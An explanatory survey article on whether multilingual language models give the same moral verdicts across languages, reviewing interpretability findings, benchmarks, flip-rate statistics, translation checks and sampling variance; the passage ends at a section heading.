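# Moral judgments and moral concepts across languages in multilingual language models

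## What does it mean for a language model's moral views to be the same in every language?

A multilingual language model is trained on text in several languages and can answer in any of them. Some researchers test the moral behaviour of these models by asking the same question in several languages and comparing the answers. Others examine the network's internal states to see whether it represents a concept such as fairness the same way in English and Arabic text. Here, "moral views" means regularities in a model's outputs and internal states, and does not imply that a model holds opinions as a person does.

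*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a model that judged the same story differently in English and Chinese. In the story, a young man's girlfriend of only six months, a recovering addict, is pregnant, and his wealthy parents refuse her any financial support unless she first takes a paternity test. The model condemned the parents' ultimatum when it judged the story in English but supported the parents when it judged a standard Chinese translation.

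The pair of answers proves little on its own. The translation may have shifted the tone, or rewording the English version might have changed the verdict just as easily. We also can't tell from these two answers whether the model uses different moral concepts in Chinese, or whether Chinese readers would side with the parents.

### Four levels of agreement

The easiest level to observe is the verdict, the model's final answer to a moral dilemma, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". Researchers usually compare verdicts on parallel items, which are the same dilemmas in several languages, and report a flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes with the language.

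A model's stated reasons, the explanation it writes for its verdict, can differ between languages just as sharply. In another dilemma from Li and colleagues, a couple who have lost their apartment to their child's medical debts move in with relatives, and the hosts object when the guests shower together. The English answer faulted the hosts for burdening people under extreme stress because of a vague discomfort. The Chinese answer supported the hosts because homeowners may set basic rules and shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. Li and colleagues chose this case because both the verdict and the reasons changed, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Verdicts can also change while the reasons stay similar. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in six languages and found that verdicts differed across languages. Yet the explanations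 from the model they examined most closely relied on the same ethical framework in five of the six.

Both depend on the model's internal representations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. A written explanation does not reliably describe them. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the steps by which the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. A model's account of its moral reasoning may be wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues vary the "reasoning language", in which the model writes out its reasoning, separately from the "input language" of the dilemma, but they do not claim to control the underlying computation.

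The last level is cultural fit, which is how closely a model's answers in a language match the recorded values of the people who speak it. Measuring it requires data from those people as well as tests of the model.

### How one network handles many languages

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. A series of processing steps, called layers, then revises each list in turn. The list at a given layer is called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. Arabic and English text pass through the same layers, but the design doesn't require a sentence and its translation to end up with similar numbers. A network could in principle keep the hidden states for each language in a separate region.

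Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested for such separation with 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. Raw similarity between long lists of numbers is hard to interpret, so they used a baseline. At each layer they checked whether

cos(English sentence, its translation) > cos(English sentence, unrelated Chinese sentence),

where cos is the cosine similarity of two hidden states, a measure of how nearly they point in the same direction. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the translations came out closer, most clearly in the middle layers.

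Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern using a different method in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on five languages, broke the models' computation into features (recurring patterns of activity), and scored each feature by how evenly it fired across the languages. In their 12-layer models, the early and late layers were more language-specific, and the middle layers held the features shared across languages. Their four-layer models did not show this pattern, so it seems to require enough layers.

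In a model trained mostly on English text, the shared middle layers are apparently not quite neutral between languages. Wu and colleagues applied the final step of Llama-3, which turns hidden states into words, to its intermediate layers while it processed Chinese text. Through much of the later half of the network, the English equivalent of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word itself. A model trained mostly on Chinese text showed the reverse on English input. Harrasse and colleagues also trained a model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English, and the shared middle layers appeared there too, so sharing does not depend on English. But English can still influence what is shared, and a notion of fairness that the languages have in common might come mostly from English text.

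Researchers look for a particular concept by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. They train it on labelled texts, often in pairs. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a pair in which the narrator either exposes or covers up the truth about an employee. The probe learns to use the hidden states to distinguish the two kinds of text, and the researchers then test it on texts it has not seen. If a probe trained only on English texts also classifies Chinese texts correctly, the model encodes the distinction in at least partly the same way in both languages.

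A successful probe shows that information is present and easy to read, but not that the model uses it when it answers. The classifier may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies wrongdoing in the examples, such as angry vocabulary. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because a simple classifier can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

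Intervention is the stronger test. Researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and watch the output. Doing this by adding a vector is called steering. For example, when Anthropic's team swapped a model's internal concept of Texas for that of California, its answer to a question about a state capital changed from Austin to Sacramento. Wu and colleagues used interventions to argue that the shared space is more than a "vestigial byproduct" of training.

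### Shared concepts and matching verdicts

A language model may use shared or separate representations of moral concepts across languages, and its moral judgments may match or differ between them. All four combinations are possible, and each would produce a different pattern in the data.

| | Verdicts match across languages | Verdicts differ across languages |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared representations** | A probe trained in one language works in the others. Steering with a vector from one language shifts verdicts in all of them. The flip rate between languages is no higher than the rate from rewording within one language. | Probes transfer and steering carries over, yet verdicts flip between languages more often than rewording can explain. The difference arises after the shared layers, or in how the model turns a shared assessment into an answer. |
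| **Separate representations** | Each language has a probe that works, but probes fail to transfer and steering through one language leaves the others alone. Verdicts agree anyway, perhaps because texts in both languages condemn the same acts. | Probes fail to transfer, steering stays local and verdicts flip. The model behaves like several monolingual models in one. |

A model can fall in the top right cell, with the same concept but different judgments across languages, just because its thresholds differ. Suppose it scores every story for wrongness on the same scale in both languages and answers "wrong" when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 in English and 0.7 in Chinese, a story that scores 0.6 is "wrong" in English and "not wrong" in Chinese. Only stories that score between the two thresholds get different answers.

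The bottom left cell is easy to overlook because a verdict carries little information. Two unrelated procedures that each answer "wrong" to 30% of items will agree on 58% of them by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Real dilemmas also include many easy cases on which almost any procedure gives the same answer. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless the items are hard and the comparison corrects for chance agreement.

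Real models will seldom fit exactly into one cell, because sharing is a matter of degree. Anthropic found that the proportion of features Claude 3.5 Haiku shares between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model. A model could also share its concept of harm across languages but not its concept of purity.

### Why the question matters

Consistency across languages matters in practice because people take moral advice from these models, usually in one language. Someone who asks in Chinese about a family quarrel can't tell whether the model would have given the opposite advice in English, and neither can a developer who checks the model's behaviour only in English.

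The theoretical reason is that learned representations may converge. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that different neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways, and proposed that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. John Wentworth's earlier essay *Alignment By Default* made a version of this argument for human values. It relies on natural abstractions, which are concepts that keep only the information about a thing that matters at a distance. The concept "tree", for example, leaves out the position of every molecule. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple internal encoding of human values, but only about a 10% chance that this and every other step towards a well-aligned AI would succeed. He later said that the 70% figure applied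 to the things humans care about, and that the status of "human values" themselves was less certain. More recently, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) described models as encoding moral concepts in a way "isomorphic to human judgment".

If a multilingual model develops one internal format for text from very different societies, that format looks less like an accident of English. Anthropic interprets the features that Claude shares across English, French and Chinese as a sign of "conceptual universality". Harrasse and colleagues see some support in their own results for the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues.

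A shared space inside one model cannot establish that the model has converged on human moral concepts, though it may have. Huh and colleagues compared separate networks, whereas the languages of a multilingual model share one set of parameters, and a common format may just be the efficient way to store them. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared 21 models with human respondents on the meaning of abstract concepts and found that the models resembled one another much more than they resembled the humans. In the OLMo family of models, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found distinct but overlapping directions for different moral concerns, with no sign of the grouping that moral psychologists propose. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that some of the apparent alignment between models may reflect spurious correlation.

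A consistent model can also be wrong. A model that answered "not wrong" to every dilemma would have a flip rate of zero. A model that applied American norms in every language would also be consistent, but it would serve Hindi speakers badly wherever their norms differ. People are not fully consistent across languages either. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which people more readily accept sacrificing one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. Li and colleagues say the goal should depend on context, because some uses call for identical answers everywhere and others call for local adaptation.

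### The instruments

Most of the tests come from moral psychology, and they do not all measure the same level.

Moral Foundations Theory sorts moral concerns into a few categories that its proponents regard as universal, though cultures weight them differently. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its questionnaire asks people how relevant various considerations are to their moral decisions and whether they agree with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" (reproduced in *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations*). The first version's five-factor structure failed to hold in a study of 27 countries, according to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*. A 2023 revision, the MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality and proportionality and performs better across languages. Work on language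 models often uses the categories without the questionnaire. Li and colleagues, for instance, use them to code which concerns are prominent in a story.

The Defining Issues Test separates reasons from verdicts. The respondent resolves a dilemma, then picks the four most important of 12 considerations and ranks them. In an example from Khandelwal and colleagues, a software engineer must choose between fixing a bug that endangers customers' privacy and officiating at his best friend's wedding. The four ranks earn 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, and the "P-score" is the total for considerations that appeal to abstract principles of justice and rights. A respondent who ranks such considerations first and third scores 60, however they resolve the dilemma. The score is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which critics say gives too much weight to reasoning and too little to intuition.

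In the Moral Machine dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups that differ in species, age, gender, fitness, social status or number. The original experiment gathered some 40 million human responses. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) turned the dilemmas into text in 107 languages. They stress that the human responses show what people prefer, not what a car should do.

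Two datasets cover more everyday situations. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of English scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, utility and commonsense morality. When researchers translate it, the answer key stays the same, so a model that scores well in Hindi has matched the original English-language judgments. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduced UniMoral, which avoids that problem by using judgments collected separately from speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Kumar and Jurgens still produced the scenarios in English, partly with a language model and partly from Reddit posts, then machine-translated them and checked the results by hand. Three people judged each scenario in each language, so the majority answer is weak evidence of what Hindi or Arabic speakers in general believe.

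## Do models give different moral verdicts in different languages?

Models often give different moral verdicts in different languages, but the frequency depends heavily on the model, the languages and the type of question. The widest gaps appear in older or smaller models and in languages such as Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. A large test from October 2026, which included leading commercial models, found much closer agreement, though only among six languages with plenty of online text.

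The published figures are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. Some calculate how far a model's choices in each language are from those of human respondents. Others count how often its verdicts match an answer key. Few report the flip rate, which is how often a model's verdict on the same case changes between languages.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The widest comparison is MultiTP, a dataset in which Jin and colleagues turned the Moral Machine's self-driving-car dilemmas into text. They generated 460 short English scenarios, most of which vary only one characteristic. For example, a scenario might put one boy against one elderly man, so that only age differs. They then used Google Translate to produce versions in the other languages. Because models sometimes favour whichever option comes last, each scenario appears once with the two groups in each order,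 for a total of 98,440 prompts across 107 languages, including English.

Many chatbots decline to choose who should die. Jin and colleagues therefore wrote the start of the answer themselves, ending in "it should save...", and let the model finish the sentence. From the completions they calculated six percentages for each model in each language:

- humans spared over pets
- more lives over fewer
- women over men
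- the young over the old
- the fit over the less fit
- people of high status over people of low status

The human responses to the original experiment yield the same six percentages. If p stands for a list of six such numbers, each between 0 and 1, the misalignment score is the straight-line distance between the human list and the model's:

misalignment = √[(p₁,human − p₁,model)² + … + (p₆,human − p₆,model)²]

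A perfect match scores 0. The maximum is √6, about 2.45, when the model and the humans are at opposite extremes on all six dimensions. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points on each dimension. The human data are grouped by country and the model data by language, so Jin and colleagues matched them using population statistics, which gives only a rough match for English or Spanish.

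They tested 19 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Only three had an average score below 0.6 across languages, with more weight given to languages with more speakers. All three are from Meta's Llama family, and the best, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.55. GPT-4 scored 0.81, and GPT-4o Mini came last at 1.45.

Every model's choices varied with the language. Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four groups by how Llama 3.1 70B chose in them. In three groups the model always put humans before animals, and in the fourth it gave animals more weight. The fourth includes Georgian, Dutch, Tamil and Yoruba, which have no obvious culture in common.

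A language's misalignment score was not significantly correlated with its number of speakers in any of the 19 models, with correlations ranging from −0.07 to 0.09. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi and 0.68 in Spanish, compared with 0.57 in Maltese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Jin and colleagues conclude that models are not significantly more misaligned in low-resource languages on this test.

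That conclusion needs some care because the number of speakers is a poor stand-in for the amount of training text. Hindi has several times as many speakers as German but far less text online. The misalignment score can also favour a model that picks at random over one that always picks the side people prefer. Suppose people spare the favoured side 70% of the time on all six dimensions. A model that always picks that side is 0.3 away from people on each, so its misalignment is 0.3 × √6 = 0.73. A model that cannot process the text and picks at random is only 0.2 away on each, so its misalignment is 0.49.

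Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o Mini's poor result mainly to its choosing the same side almost every time, where human respondents were divided. By contrast, in a group of languages that includes Luxembourgish, Llama 3.1 70B chose the fit over the less fit about half the time. The model may have been indifferent to fitness, or it may have had little grasp of the question, and we can't tell which from a good score in a small language.

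Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, ran the Moral Machine on a smaller scale, testing five models (Falcon, Gemini, Llama, GPT and MPT) on 6,500 scenarios in ten languages. They also found that the same model's preferences differed between languages.

However, the two studies contradict each other on Llama 3. Vida and colleagues report that it departed from human values more than most other models and preferred saving fewer people to saving more. Jin and colleagues found that the two Llama 3 models they tested were among the three closest to human choices, and spared the larger group 74% and 83% of the time on average.

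The two studies may contradict each other because they worded the question differently. Vida and colleagues asked the models which action to take. Jin and colleagues had noticed that models tend to choose the word "swerving" over "keeping going", so they asked whom to save instead. If this explains the contradiction, the form of the question can reverse a preference that seemed fairly stable across languages.

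### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Two studies from 2024 looked at a few dilemmas in more depth. The models they tested are long out of date, but the ranking of languages they found has appeared again since.

Khandelwal and colleagues gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B nine dilemmas, five of them from the Defining Issues Test, in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. Each dilemma had 48 versions, with the options and the moral considerations in different orders. The models could answer yes, no or "can't decide".

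GPT-4's verdicts agreed across languages much more often than those of the other two models. All three models agreed in every language on some dilemmas, such as whether to hire a minority candidate in a town with a biased community, which they all favoured. Every model gave different verdicts in different languages on whether students should occupy a university building to protest against the Vietnam War.

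GPT-4's P-score, the Defining Issues Test's measure of principled reasoning, was nearly as high in Russian (53.3) as in English (55.7). Yet its verdicts differed from the English ones more in Russian than in any other language. A model can therefore rank principled considerations about as highly in two languages and still reach different verdicts. Khandelwal and colleagues speculate that the model had absorbed Russian values from Russian text. They admit that this doesn't explain why its Russian and Chinese verdicts differed, since the two countries have similar values in surveys.

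*Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the same three models could apply a moral policy supplied by the user. It used four dilemmas and added Arabic to the languages tested. In one dilemma, Rajesh can rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood only by hiding the fact that he eats meat. When the prompt contained no policy, GPT-4's usual verdict on Rajesh in most other languages was the opposite of its usual verdict in English.

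They then added a policy, such as putting loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality, and told the model to decide strictly by it. Each dilemma came with nine policies and the reverse of each. A model that ignored the policy and always gave the same verdict should therefore be right about half the time. GPT-4's results in the two studies look like this:

| Language | P-score on the Defining Issues Test | Verdicts that followed the stated policy |
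|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7 | 93.3% |
| Spanish | 54.1 | 88.4% |
| Russian | 53.3 | 87.2% |
| Arabic | not tested | 79.4% |
| Chinese | 49.4 | 69.9% |
| Swahili | 47.4 | 71.5% |
| Hindi | 42.4 | 62.7% |

Hindi had the lowest scores on both measures, and its 62.7% is not far above what a model would get by ignoring the policy. The weaker models did worse. ChatGPT's P-score in Hindi was 25.6, which Khandelwal and colleagues describe as no better than picking considerations at random, and Llama 2 followed the policy in only 41.2% of Swahili cases.

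These numbers mostly measure competence. A model that fails to apply a rule stated in Hindi may have misread it, so the failure is weak evidence of which values the model would favour if it had understood. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether the differences reflect culture or are "simply an artifact of poor performance".

### Thirteen open models and three kinds of answer key

The latest version of a more recent study by Farid and colleagues covers 13 models with publicly available weights, from 2 to 70 billion parameters, including the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families released in 2026. They prompted the models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and told them to reason step by step before deciding.

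A model might look better in English just because English speakers wrote the labels. To check this, Farid and colleagues used labels from three origins. The English-origin labels come from ETHICS and from MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 cases in which someone breaks a rule for a possibly good reason. The Chinese-origin labels come from 6,072 items in CMoralEval, a benchmark that Chinese annotators wrote and labelled. The native labels come from UniMoral and were collected from speakers of each language, with 194 items per language.

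They report a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It resembles accuracy but penalises a model that does well on one answer, such as "permissible", at the expense of the other.

As expected, the models scored highest in English on every test with English-origin labels. In English, the 13 models averaged 0.72 on MoralExceptQA and 0.93 on the commonsense part of ETHICS. Their Hindi averages, calculated from the published scores for individual models, were 0.32 and 0.69.

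Chinese labels did not give Chinese the same advantage. Farid and colleagues report that Russian led on CMoralEval with a score of 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. I wouldn't call this a Russian strength, because guessing should score about 0.5 on questions with two possible answers.

The lead is also too small to mean much. English is marginally ahead in an average of the published scores for individual models, and the study's own introduction describes English as the leader.

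On the native labels the gaps are large. English averaged 0.75, followed by Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Arabic and finally Hindi at 0.32. The averages hide big differences between models, as two of the 13 show:

| Language | Chinese-origin labels, average of 13 models | Native labels, average of 13 models | Native labels, Llama 3.1 8B | Native labels, Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
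| Spanish | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Arabic | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

On the Chinese-origin labels, the Hindi average works out to 0.37, slightly above Arabic. On the native labels, the Hindi average is 0.32, but Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B did about as well in Hindi as in English, while the other 11 models scored between 0.13 and 0.35. A model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0.33 if the correct answers are evenly split. Scores this low suggest that many models no longer distinguished between the options, or gave answers that the software could not read. They are weak evidence of a distinct moral outlook in Hindi.

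Tests with easy questions can miss differences between languages. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, scored between 0.94 and 0.99 in all six languages on the commonsense part of ETHICS, which covers clearly wrong acts. On UniMoral's dilemmas, its scores ranged from 0.30 in Arabic to 0.67 in Spanish.

### Why accuracy is not consistency

A model can get the same score against an answer key in two languages whether its verdicts always match or often differ. Suppose it gets 75 of 100 yes-or-no items right in both English and Chinese. Its verdicts are identical if it misses the same 25 items in both languages, but they differ on 50 items if the two sets of errors don't overlap.

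With two possible answers and one shared key, verdicts differ exactly when one is right and the other wrong. So if the accuracies are a and b, the flip rate d must satisfy

|a − b| ≤ d ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b).

The accuracy gap between two languages gives only the minimum share of verdicts that differ. MultiTP's misalignment score can also miss differences, because a model can be equally far from human preferences in two languages but in different directions.

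Farid and colleagues also counted how often verdicts differed between languages, pooling all their models. On the English-origin items, English verdicts differed from Spanish ones on 18% of items, from Russian ones on 20% and from Chinese ones on 21%. On the Chinese-origin items, English and Chinese verdicts differed on 18%, even though the scores in the two languages were fairly similar.

The native labels produce the reverse pattern. English, Spanish and Russian verdicts differed on only 9% to 13% of UniMoral items, yet the English score was 0.18 higher than the Russian one. UniMoral has a separate answer key for each language, so a model can give the same verdict in English and Russian and be marked right in one and wrong in the other because the annotators disagreed. With a shared key, and if the scores were plain accuracies over the same answers, the gap could not be larger than the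 share of items on which the verdicts differed. Part of the Russian shortfall may therefore come from verdicts that stayed the same when the local labels changed. Unreadable answers and the difference between F1 and accuracy could also contribute.

These flip rates still include disagreement that would occur within a single language, for instance from rewording, so they are upper estimates of the effect of language.

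### Tests of newer commercial models

*Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (Basu, Kolari and Yu, 2025) compared models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in high-resource and low-resource languages. A judge model graded the answers on a five-point scale in five categories. GPT-5 had the best average in every category, and the other models were less consistent across languages. For harm prevention, GPT-5 averaged 4.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.98. Grades have the same limitation as accuracy, since two answers can both earn a 4 and give opposite advice.

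Verdicts still change with language in newer work. Farid and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nair, Gressel and Achuthan, who found that language significantly changed how models categorised the same helping scenarios in ten languages.

The strongest evidence for consistency comes from Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 sol and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The languages were English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The material was up to 105 short stories about acceptable acts, clear violations or contested cases.

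Their design separates a model's judgment from its habits of answering. They asked each question in opposite wordings, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?". If a model's replies imply "wrong" 70% of the time under the first wording and 90% under the second, its judgment score is the average, 0.8. Half the difference, −0.1, measures its lean towards answering "no". With yes-or-no answers, every model showed that lean in every language, by 0.11 on average, but its size depended on the combination of model and language. A researcher who asked only whether the act was wrong could mistake a stronger habit of saying "no" in one language for greater leniency.

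Negative questions cause a bigger error. If someone asks "Do you not agree with what Finn did?", "yes" can mean "yes, I agree" or "yes, that's right, I don't". Languages and models differ in which meaning they follow. Huang and colleagues compared the opening word of each reply with the meaning of the full sentence, as judged by another model. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The full sentences gave nearly the same judgments as replies with no required format. In such cases the model used "yes" differently, but its moral verdict was the same.

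To compare languages, Huang and colleagues had the models choose between complete statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did", and correlated the scores across stories. Scores from the same model in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language. The average change in a story's score was 0.10 between languages and 0.15 between models. On these stories, changing the model altered the judgments more than changing the language.

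The correlation of 0.88 overstates how closely the verdicts agree, because every model condemns the violations and accepts the harmless acts. Among the contested stories alone, the correlation was 0.70 for the same model in two languages and 0.62 for different models. Correlation is also unaffected by uniform shifts. If a model scored every story 0.1 lower in Japanese, the correlation would be perfect, but stories near the threshold would still get a different verdict.

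When models answered in a free sentence, 81% of the story scores were at one extreme or the other, and scores changed by an average of 0.07 between languages. Complete reversals on 7 in 100 stories would produce the same average change. That rate is well below the 18% to 21% that Farid and colleagues found on English-origin items, but the two studies used different models, stories and languages, and Huang and colleagues left out replies that took no clear side.

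To test whether each model keeps its own moral profile across languages, they took 48 patterns, one for each model in each language, removed what all the models had in common, and looked for each pattern's closest match. In 39 cases the closest match was the same model in another language, compared with about 5 expected by chance. With free sentences the number fell to 15, perhaps because most of those scores were at the extremes and left little detail to match.

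Models differed a good deal in how similar their profiles were across languages. Correlations between a model's profiles in different languages ran from 0.69 to 0.97 for GPT-6.1 sol, from about zero to 0.54 for GPT-6 luna, and from 0.14 to 0.50 for Qwen3.8 27B. Recent models are evidently not always consistent. Huang and colleagues did not test Hindi, Arabic or Swahili, so their results don't show whether the newest models have closed the gaps that earlier studies found in those languages.

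## How much of the difference comes from translation, chance or weak command of a language?

A model can call an act wrong in English but acceptable in Hindi without applying different moral standards. The Hindi version may describe the act in milder terms, the model's answers may vary even when the same question is repeated in English, or the model may have misread the Hindi. Any of these could account for a good part of the flip rates that researchers report, and few studies check for all of them.

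### Translation

The most detailed evidence that moral content survives translation comes from Polish. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet to translate about 50,000 English Reddit and Twitter posts into Polish, for roughly $200. Human annotators had already labelled the posts with the moral foundations they expressed.

Skórski then compared the two versions using LaBSE, a model that turns sentences from many languages into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the sentences have similar meanings. The posts and their translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. Claude Sonnet also graded around 200 translations from each of ten groups of posts and found no problems in 94.6% of them. Its grades are less independent because it had also made the translations, although Skórski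 reports human validation of the scores.

The last check used simple classifiers that detect a moral foundation from the embeddings. Skórski scored them by how reliably they ranked posts that expressed the foundation above posts that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. For care in the Reddit posts, the score was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. Across the five foundations and ten groups of posts, the median gap between the two languages was 0.018.

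This is good evidence that researchers can use translated posts to study which moral concerns people raise. Comparing verdicts requires more evidence, because a translation can make an act sound worse while the post remains recognisably about loyalty. In an example from Skórski, a Reddit user asks whether it was wrong to sleep with a woman to break up a couple. The Polish translation is grammatical, but it replaces the neutral English phrase with a coarse verb. This could lead a reader or a model to judge the narrator more harshly without changing the foundation label.

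The classifiers' performance dropped most on authority, where the Reddit score fell from 0.801 to 0.785. Skórski attributes this to real cultural differences in how Polish discourse expresses authority, which is hard to accept because every Polish post is a translation of an English one and keeps its English label. Losses in translation or weaker embeddings for Polish are simpler explanations. Skórski suggests asking trained Polish speakers to relabel a sample, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

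Farid and colleagues also used LaBSE to check their translations, which came from the SeamlessM4T system. They randomly chose ten scenarios from each of three groups: those that every model judged correctly in all six languages, those that every model misjudged in all six, and those that every model judged correctly in the original but wrongly in every translation. On a simplified map of the embeddings, the six versions of a scenario sat close together and away from other scenarios. Farid and colleagues concluded that translation was unlikely to be the main cause of the differences between languages.

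The map rules out gross errors, such as a translation that describes a different event. But unrelated stories are easy to tell apart, and because the map has to fit all of them, a change from "took" to "stole" would barely show. A stronger test, which the plots don't provide, would check whether the scenarios that models misjudged only in translation had less faithful translations than the scenarios they judged correctly in every language.

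Another common check is back-translation, in which a system translates the text back into the original language and researchers compare the result with the source. Farid and colleagues used it on a dictionary of morally loaded words, and the average similarity between the original and back-translated words ranged from 0.68 for Arabic to 0.81 for Hindi. Back-translation misses an error when translating back undoes it. The coarse Polish verb, for example, could easily come back as "slept with". English "wrong" can mean either immoral or incorrect, so a translation that uses a word for "incorrect" may come back as "wrong" and pass the check, even though the meaning of the question has changed.

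Farid and colleagues also argue that the differences persist on UniMoral, whose scenarios are machine translations from English. They describe the scenarios as native to each language, so that translation plays no part, but only the human judgments are native.

Varying the translator is a more convincing approach. Huang and colleagues made four machine translations of each story in each language, two with translation services and two with language models, and used two of the four in the test. An automatic screen flagged 184 translations, and the team excluded 71 after reading them. They also wrote the questions separately in each language, so no translator had to find an equivalent for "wrong". The models' judgments of some contested stories still differed across languages. Li and colleagues also saw the same English–Chinese pattern when they switched to Google Translate.

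Errors specific to one translation system therefore can't explain everything. Two systems can still make the same change when a language has no neutral equivalent. Korean verb endings, for instance, mark the speaker's relationship to the listener, so a Korean translation of a quarrel has to indicate that relationship even where the English doesn't.

### Chance

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model calls an act wrong 80% of the time in English and 80% of the time in Chinese. A researcher who takes one answer in each language will see them disagree with probability

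0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The flip rate is 32% although language has no effect at all. Two answers to the same English question would disagree just as often.

Flip rates between languages therefore mean little until researchers compare them with flip rates within a language. If the model answers "wrong" with probability p in English and q in Chinese, and the answers are independent, then

- disagreement between the languages is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
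- average disagreement within each language is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)
- the first minus the second is (p − q)².

Suppose a model condemns an act with probability p = 0.8 in English and q = 0.6 in Chinese. Its verdicts then differ between the languages 44% of the time. But repeated verdicts also differ 32% of the time within English and 48% within Chinese, an average of 40%, so only 4 of the 44 percentage points come from the change of language. Those 4 points are the square of the difference between p and q. Squaring makes real effects look small, since the model is 20 points less likely to condemn the act in Chinese. A good study would report p and q as well as the flip rates.

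Farid and colleagues found that the models' verdicts flipped between English and Spanish 18% of the time. Chance alone would produce this rate if, on every item, the models had the same usual verdict in both languages and gave it 90% of the time in each (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18). Chance could account for much less of the flipping, but they didn't repeat items within each language in this comparison, so their data can't show how much.

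Researchers can remove the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model choose its most probable next token at every step. This makes the results repeatable, but not necessarily representative of the model's usual answers. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. At zero temperature it always answered 1986. With ordinary randomness its answers varied, but they averaged 1991.7, close to the correct year, 1992.

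Piratla and colleagues wanted to know why models answer factual questions less accurately in some languages. One possibility is bias, meaning that the model favours a different answer in the second language. The other is variance, meaning that it favours the same answer but is less sure of it. Repeated sampling can distinguish them, and the same logic works for moral verdicts. Suppose researchers ask a question 11 times in each language and keep the majority verdict:

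| Chance of answering "wrong" | Single verdicts disagree | Majority verdicts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in English, 80% in Chinese | 32% | 2% |
| 80% in English, 30% in Chinese | 62% | 91% |

Disagreement from variance shrinks as the samples accumulate, while disagreement from bias grows.

Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As they averaged more samples, the answers in different languages moved closer together. They estimate that 90% to 95% of the questions showed no bias. When a model answered very confidently in the language a question came from, the gap between languages nearly disappeared.

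Those percentages may not carry over to moral questions. In an appendix, Piratla and colleagues found that most of the accuracy loss in Gemini 2.0 models involved names, and that leaving the names as they appeared in the original language recovered 60% to 70% of the loss. Few moral dilemmas depend on recognising an obscure name. Majority voting also hides differences in how consistently a model gives a verdict. A model that condemns an act 95% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Chinese will usually produce the same majority verdict in both.

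### Rewording and reformatting

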